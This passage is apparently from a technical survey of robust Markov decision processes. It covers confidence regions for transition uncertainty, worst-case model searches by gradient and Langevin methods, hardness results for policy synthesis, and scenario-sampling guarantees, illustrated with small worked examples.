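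This requires much more computation. With 1,000 states and 25 parameters, w has 26,000 coefficients, and every state adds a condition on a 26-by-26 matrix. If the policy is also unknown, the conditions contain products of the policy and w, so Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem solve a sequence of convex problems. The sequence may end at a suboptimal policy, but the bound for that policy is still sound.

### Confidence regions learned from data

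When U comes from data, its shape is partly a choice. Statisticians often use a single region for all the unknowns,

(ξ − ξ̂)ᵀ H (ξ − ξ̂) ≤ ρ

where ξ̂ is the estimate, the matrix H describes how precisely the data determine each unknown, and ρ is large enough for the region to contain the true ξ with, say, 95 per cent probability. This region is coupled even if separate experiments supplied the data for each row. Independent errors are rarely all large at once, and the region leaves out the models in which they are.

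An agent makes 1,000 different deliveries, each with its own unknown success probability. Past data give an estimate of 0.5 for each probability, with a standard error of 0.01, so the estimated expected number of successes is 500. The table shows how large an expected number one can guarantee with 95 per cent confidence, assuming the errors in the estimates are independent and normally distributed.

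| Uncertainty set | Guaranteed expected successes |
|---|---|
| One joint region | 489.6 |
| One interval per delivery | 459.4 |
| Smallest independent set around the joint region | 172.2 |

The last row shows that enclosing a confidence region can be a bad idea. The joint region limits only the total squared error, so any single estimate can be off by almost 33 standard errors if all the others are exact. The enclosure allows all 1,000 estimates to be off by that much at once.

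It is better to build a separate region for each state and action from the start. If each region misses its true row with probability at most δ/N, where N is the number of rows, then by the union bound, the probability of missing at least one is at most δ. The product of the regions therefore contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ, even if the errors in different rows are dependent. This guarantee holds whether or not the product contains the joint region.

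The union bound causes little of the loss. An interval for one delivery extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. This grows to 4.06 with 1,000 deliveries and to 5.45 with a million. Most of the loss arises because every row can now reach its worst-case limit at the same time. Even the joint region is more cautious than the direct 95 per cent bound of 499.5 on the total, but that bound works only because the total is a simple sum.

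Enclosing or splitting a region never removes the true model, so the final guarantee has at least the region's coverage. It holds for all policies simultaneously, including one that a planner chose after seeing the region.

The shape of the region for a single row matters too. A region that limits errors in every direction has to grow with the number of possible successors, although only errors that lower the value do any harm. *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2019) uses a rough estimate of the optimal values to choose a better shape, giving different successors different weights in the norm. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* does without an explicit region. In each update, it computes the level that

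Σ q(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)]

exceeds with probability 1 − α when q follows its posterior distribution, the distribution that combines prior beliefs with the data. The update is still a γ-contraction, so value iteration works as before. Suppose the posterior is roughly normal, a row has 101 possible successors and α is 0.00005. A region for the whole row then extends about 12.8 standard deviations in every direction, but the percentile lies only 3.9 standard deviations below the mean. The resulting guarantee is a statement about the posterior, so it also depends on the prior.

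An enclosing set that is too large can worsen decisions as well as lower the bounds. In a test by Li and colleagues, a planner decides when to repair a machine with ten possible conditions, using a joint confidence region learned from a record of the machine's past behaviour. Under the machine's true probabilities, policies planned with the s-rectangular enclosure of that region cost up to 30 per cent more than those from the conic method, and policies planned with the (s,a)-rectangular enclosure cost up to 60 per cent more. With five unknowns and 500 observations, the conic method reached a cost between 6.04 and 6.06, close to the 5.98 achievable when the probabilities are known. This is a single small example, and it measures the policies' actual cost, not their guarantees.

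### When the enclosure loses nothing

An enclosure is exact for a given policy if some worst table in U′ also belongs to U. This always holds for factor models whose rewards depend only on the state and the action. It also holds when moving a shared parameter in one direction makes the outcome worse everywhere the parameter applies. If both gates opened with probability p, the worst case would be p = 0.4 at both, and the enclosure's 0.16 would be the true robust value. Many engineering parameters have this property. For example, a higher failure rate for a component usually makes the outcome worse in every state where the agent relies on it.

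One can often check whether the bound is exact after computing it. Robust value iteration also returns the worst rows it found, and the bound is exact if a single allowed parameter value produces all the rows at the states the policy can reach. A failed check doesn't prove that the bound is loose, because other equally bad rows may agree on a parameter value, but it does suggest where to split the parameter range. In the original example, the first gate's row requires p = 0.4 and the second gate's row requires p = 0.6, so the natural next step is to split the range of p between those values.

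## Searching for the worst model: gradient methods and sampling, and what they cannot certify

An enclosing set gives a lower bound on the robust value. Searching inside the uncertainty set for models under which the agent performs badly gives upper bounds. The worst case is at least as bad as any model the search finds, so a search can refute a safety claim but can't prove one.

In the two-gate example, the success probability is p(1 − p), with p between 0.4 and 0.6. Someone who tests only p = 0.5 finds 0.25 and would wrongly certify that the policy meets a requirement of 0.245. A test at p = 0.4 gives 0.24, which proves that the policy fails this requirement. No p in this range gives less than 0.24, but no finite number of tests alone can prove this.

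Tests can prove a lower bound on the value if one also knows how fast it can change. The slope of p(1 − p) is 1 − 2p, which stays between −0.2 and 0.2 on this interval, and every allowed p is within 0.1 of 0.5. The single test at 0.5 therefore proves that the success probability is at least 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.23. With many parameters, this takes too many tests. A grid with ten values for each of 25 parameters has 10²⁵ points.

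### Following the gradient

Most searches start from some model and repeatedly change its parameters in the direction that hurts the agent most. Li and colleagues derive a formula for the gradient, which gives this direction. The formula sums a product of three numbers over all transitions: how often the agent takes the action in the state where the transition starts, how good the outcome is after the transition, and how fast the transition's probability changes with the parameter.

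In the gates example, the agent passes the first gate with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, so it succeeds with probability p(1 − p). Raising p helps the agent at the first gate and hurts it at the second, giving a gradient of (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. This is zero at p = 0.5, so a gradient search for the worst case that starts there never moves. It returns a success probability of 0.25, which is the agent's best case.

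Random noise gets the search out of such places. In the method that Li and colleagues call projected Langevin dynamics, each step follows the gradient, adds a random displacement and, if the result lies outside the uncertainty set, moves to the nearest allowed point. They prove that the expected gap between the model it finds and the true worst case is at most ε after about

exp(c·qᵇ) / εᵃ

steps, where q is the number of unknown parameters and a, b and c are constants. For a fixed q this is polynomial in 1/ε, but it grows exponentially with q. By Markov's inequality, the gap exceeds ε/δ with probability at most δ.

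In principle, running the search long enough and subtracting ε/δ from the value it finds gives a certificate that holds with high probability. In practice, this requires knowing the constants and running the search for exponentially many steps. Li and colleagues ran their searches for 50 or 100 steps, and the theorem does not show that this was enough.

They also give a deterministic method with a much better bound on the number of steps. It treats the value as a linear function near the current table, finds the table in U that looks worst under this approximation, and moves part of the way towards it. It stops when the predicted damage from a further move is about ε. If costs lie between 0 and 1 per step, this happens after at most

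8γ² / (ε²(1 − γ)⁵)

moves, which is 6.5 billion for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. For a fixed γ the bound is polynomial, so the method can't always find the worst case unless P = NP. Li and colleagues prove that its error is at most

M(ν + 2ε)

ν measures how far U is from being s-rectangular. It is the extra damage nature could do, according to the linear approximation, if it picked the rows for each state separately. M is the largest factor by which the agent's visits to any state can differ between the models being compared. For s-rectangular sets, ν is zero, so the method finds the worst case to any desired accuracy.

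In the gate example, the method stops immediately if it starts at p = 0.5. If nature could choose the gates separately, it would lower both opening probabilities by 0.1. The linear approximation predicts a loss of 0.05 at each gate, so ν = 0.1. Since M = 1, the robust value is at least 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15. This bound is sound but weaker than the 0.16 already obtained from the enclosing set. The error bound can never give a better guarantee than the enclosing set, because its proof first replaces U with the smallest s-rectangular set containing it.

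Li and colleagues compared the randomised search with the deterministic method on a 5-by-5 grid with 2,400 unknown parameters and a joint ellipsoid as the uncertainty set. The randomised search found more damaging models for small ellipsoids, and the two methods agreed for large ones. On 2-by-2 grids, the randomised search found worst-case costs up to 80 per cent higher. It was also quicker, taking 310 to 429 seconds on average, against 499 to 1,950 for the deterministic method. These results prove that the deterministic method missed bad models, but not that the randomised search found the worst ones, since nobody knows the true worst cases for these sets.

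The deterministic method did better on s-rectangular sets, where its guarantee applies. With 400 states and ten actions, it took 1,120 seconds, while an earlier gradient method took 5,328. The earlier method would have needed more than 10¹⁸ steps to guarantee an error of 0.01 on even the smallest test, which had 100 states. Li and colleagues instead stopped it once a step changed the value by at most 0.00002, a rule they say has no theoretical justification.

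### A single ball around the whole table

The shape of some coupled sets makes the search easier. Kumar and colleagues study one such set, the ball of all tables within distance β of an estimate P̂. The known hardness proofs do not settle the complexity of certification for this ball.

Nature divides the error budget among the rows, giving each an amount b(s, a), and shifts all rows in a common direction k, so the worst table is P̂ − bkᵀ. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which describes how such a change affects the inverse of a matrix, turns the robust value into

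V(π, P̂) − max over b and k of γ⟨k, v⟩⟨d, b⟩ / (1 + γ⟨k, v_b⟩)

The angle brackets stand for sums of products. The list v contains the policy's values under the estimate, d contains the policy's expected discounted visits to each state and action, and v_b contains the values the policy would have if b were the reward. The loss is large if the agent often visits rows with large errors and those errors push it towards states with low values. The denominator corrects for the effect of this push on later visits.

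To check whether the loss can reach some level λ, one multiplies both sides by the denominator. For a fixed b, the condition is then linear in k, so the best k has a simple formula and only b is left to find. Bisection on λ gives the loss. (The lemma in the paper states the direction of the bisection test the wrong way round, but the algorithm uses the correct one.)

For Euclidean balls, finding b means maximising the length of Ab over vectors b with no negative entries. Kumar and colleagues' approximation of this maximum isn't sound, but letting b have negative entries gives a sound one. The maximum is then β times the largest singular value of A, which is quick to compute. If this number is below λ, the true loss must be below λ too. The relaxation overstates the maximum for a given λ by a factor of at most √2, because either the positive or the negative part of the best b has at least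 half of its squared length.

The formula requires β to be small enough that no table in the ball contains a negative probability. This is a severe restriction, because the whole change that β allows may fall on one row. With 128 states, every row has an entry of at most 1/128, so a Euclidean β for the entire table can't exceed about 0.008. If the estimate gives any transition zero probability, β must be zero. The formula is therefore no use for the two gates, where the agent can't jump from the start straight to the goal.

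Each method had the same amount of time in the experiments. Bisection found much larger losses than random sampling, whether the samples were whole tables or pairs of b and k. A general-purpose local optimiser found slightly larger losses than bisection on average, though it sometimes got stuck at poor solutions. Every loss the optimiser found belongs to an actual model in the set, so bisection must have underestimated the worst-case loss in some of the tests.

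### Improving the policy during the search

For synthesis, Li and colleagues use an actor–critic method that alternates between a critic, which searches for a bad model for the current policy, and an actor, which adjusts the policy slightly to lower the cost under that model. They tested it on the machine-repair problem, this time with 25 unknown probabilities, and compared it with the conic method of Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem. The table shows the resulting policies' costs under the machine's true probabilities, for confidence regions with 95 per cent coverage. The lowest possible cost is 5.98.

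| Observations | Actor–critic | Conic method |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.48 | 13.44 |
| 1,000 | 6.96 | 10.60 |
| 2,500 | 6.36 | 6.82 |
| 5,000 | 6.29 | 6.50 |

The actor–critic method performed better than the conic method at every sample size and coverage level, and took 179 seconds on average instead of 351. The difference is largest when data are scarce, because the uncertainty set is then large and the conic method's linear rules are inaccurate. But only the conic method returns a sound bound for its policy. One could search for a policy with the actor–critic method and then compute the conic bound for it.

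Li and colleagues also claim that their method comes within ε of the best robust value after a number of policy updates proportional to 1/ε⁴, if the critic is accurate enough and the agent can reach every state from every other. Kumar and colleagues make a similar claim for balls, with 1/ε⁸ iterations in total. Both rely on a property called subgradient dominance, which implies that a policy is optimal if the gradient offers no way to improve it.

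An ordinary MDP has this property if every state has a positive starting probability. In 2023, Wang, Ho and Petrik claimed that the robust value has it too, for every closed and bounded uncertainty set. Kitamura and colleagues refuted the claim in 2026 using a counterexample with only two models.

Their example amounts to an agent that moves between two rooms and a toll gate, where each passage through the gate costs 1. In model 1, action a leads to room 1 from either room. Action b leads from room 1 to the toll gate and keeps the agent in room 2. The toll gate leads to room 2. Model 2 is the same with the rooms swapped. The agent starts in each room with probability 0.45 and at the gate with probability 0.1, and γ is 0.9.

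An agent that always takes a pays only if it starts at the gate, so its expected cost is 0.1 in both models. An agent that always takes b also pays if it starts in the wrong room, which raises the cost to 0.505. Suppose this second agent takes a with probability 0.01 in room 1. In model 1, this occasionally delays the toll, and the cost falls to 0.5046. In model 2, room 1 is the room where b is safe, and leaving it leads to more tolls, so the cost rises to 0.577. The same happens in room 2 with the models swapped. Every small change raises the worst-case cost, so a gradient method with small steps stays near 0.505, even though 0.1 is achievable.

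The proof by Wang, Ho and Petrik contains a sign error. A policy's distance from the best value is never negative, but the proof bounds it by a quantity that is never positive. A later proof by Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, which they have since withdrawn, mishandles ties between worst-case models. When several models tie for worst, the gradient method may use any weighted average of their gradients. Two opposite gradients can average to zero, so a policy can look optimal although neither gradient is zero. The proof by Li and colleagues assumes that if the average is small, the gradient for one of the models must be small. Their theorem concerns a solid region of parameters rather than two isolated models, so the toll example doesn't contradict it directly, but the theorem is left without a valid proof.

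No other efficient algorithm can rescue the general claim unless P = NP. Kitamura and colleagues prove that, for a list of models, it is NP-hard to find a memoryless policy whose worst-case cost is within ε of the best, for any

ε < γ³ / (2(1 − γ))

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and costs between 0 and 1 per step, total discounted costs range from 0 to 10, and the problem is hard even if we allow an error of 3.6. Exact gradients don't remove the difficulty, because they are already easy to compute for a list of models. The proof needs a long list, so it doesn't show that the problem is hard with only two models.

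Kitamura and colleagues also give two conditions, either of which restores the claim if every state has a positive starting probability. The first is that each policy has only one worst-case transition table, even if several cost functions tie. The second is that, among the tied models, one gives the highest cost for every state and action at once. All (s,a)-rectangular sets meet the second condition, as do r-rectangular sets if costs depend only on the state and the action. If costs may also depend on the next state, even finding the worst model for an r-rectangular set is NP-hard, by Grand-Clément's reduction from Clique. Whether the claim holds for s-rectangular sets is open, though Kitamura and colleagues conjecture that it does.

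Under either condition the number of updates is polynomial, but the bound contains the factor (1 − γ)⁻¹⁸, which is 10¹⁸ for γ = 0.9. The more recent *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda, 2026) assumes gradient dominance for both the agent and nature, and notes that this may require independent uncertainty.

A coupled set can meet the condition on unique worst cases if nature's objective includes a penalty for moving away from the estimated table. With a convex set and a large enough penalty, nature's problem becomes convex and has one solution. The penalised value exceeds the robust value by at most the largest possible penalty, so subtracting that penalty gives a sound bound. For the gates, a penalty of 2(p − ½)² changes nature's objective to ¼ + (p − ½)², whose minimum is 0.25. The largest penalty is 0.02, so the gates are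 safe at level 0.23. For large sets, the penalty may have to be so large that the bound is useless.

### Sampling models at random

Random sampling can give a guarantee without assuming anything about the structure of U, but the guarantee covers most models instead of all. Control engineers call this the scenario approach, which Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi developed in the mid-2000s. It requires a probability distribution over models, such as one derived from data.

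Fix a policy, draw N models independently, and let m be the policy's lowest value among them. With confidence 1 − δ, the policy achieves at least m in all but a fraction ε of models, provided that

N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε))

The statement can be false only if all N samples miss the fraction ε of models in which the policy does worst. The probability of this is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives N = 1,375. This number doesn't depend on how many states or parameters the model has, or on how the parameters are coupled. Each sample requires solving only one system of linear equations.

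This doesn't conflict with the hardness of certification, because the scenario approach solves an easier problem, finding a bound that holds for most models rather than all of them. For the two gates, the two bounds are close. If p is uniform between 0.4 and 0.6, the success probability is at least 0.2402 for 99 per cent of models and 0.24 in the worst case.

For the gate pairs from the hardness proof, the lowest sampled value is far from the robust value. With 30 pairs and each xᵢ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average success probability is 1/6, and the lowest value among 1,375 samples is typically about 0.12. But if every xᵢ is 0 or 1, the agent never succeeds, so the robust value is 0. Random samples almost never come close to such a model, because all 30 parameters would have to be near 0 or 1 at once.

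The formula also assumes that the policy doesn't depend on the samples. A planner who picks the policy that does best on the 1,375 models may have overfitted to them. The easiest fix is to test the chosen policy on fresh samples. Alternatively, if the planner chooses among K policies listed in advance, replacing δ by δ/K makes the guarantee hold for all of them at once. For all 59,049 deterministic policies of a model with ten states and three actions, this raises N only to 2,468. Finding the best policy for the sampled models is still the hard problem of synthesizing a policy for a list of models, but the guarantee holds for whichever of these policies a heuristic picks.

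If only the rewards are uncertain, a linear program can find the best policy for all the samples. Campi and Simone Garatti proved a bound for such convex problems, and a simple sufficient condition that follows from it is

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d)

where d is the number of unknowns in the program. With 100 unknowns and the same ε and δ, this is 22,764 samples. The program must satisfy the requirement in every sampled model, so it avoids the choice of which models to give up, which makes the percentile criterion NP-hard.

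A scenario guarantee depends on the sampling distribution as well as on the set U. If the distribution gives too little weight to icy roads, a policy that fails on ice can pass, even if U contains every icy model. More samples don't correct the weighting. They reduce ε, but only in proportion to 1/N, so covering all but one model in a billion takes about 14 billion samples at the same confidence. If an opponent can tamper with the environment, the fraction of bad models hardly matters, because the opponent can choose one of them.
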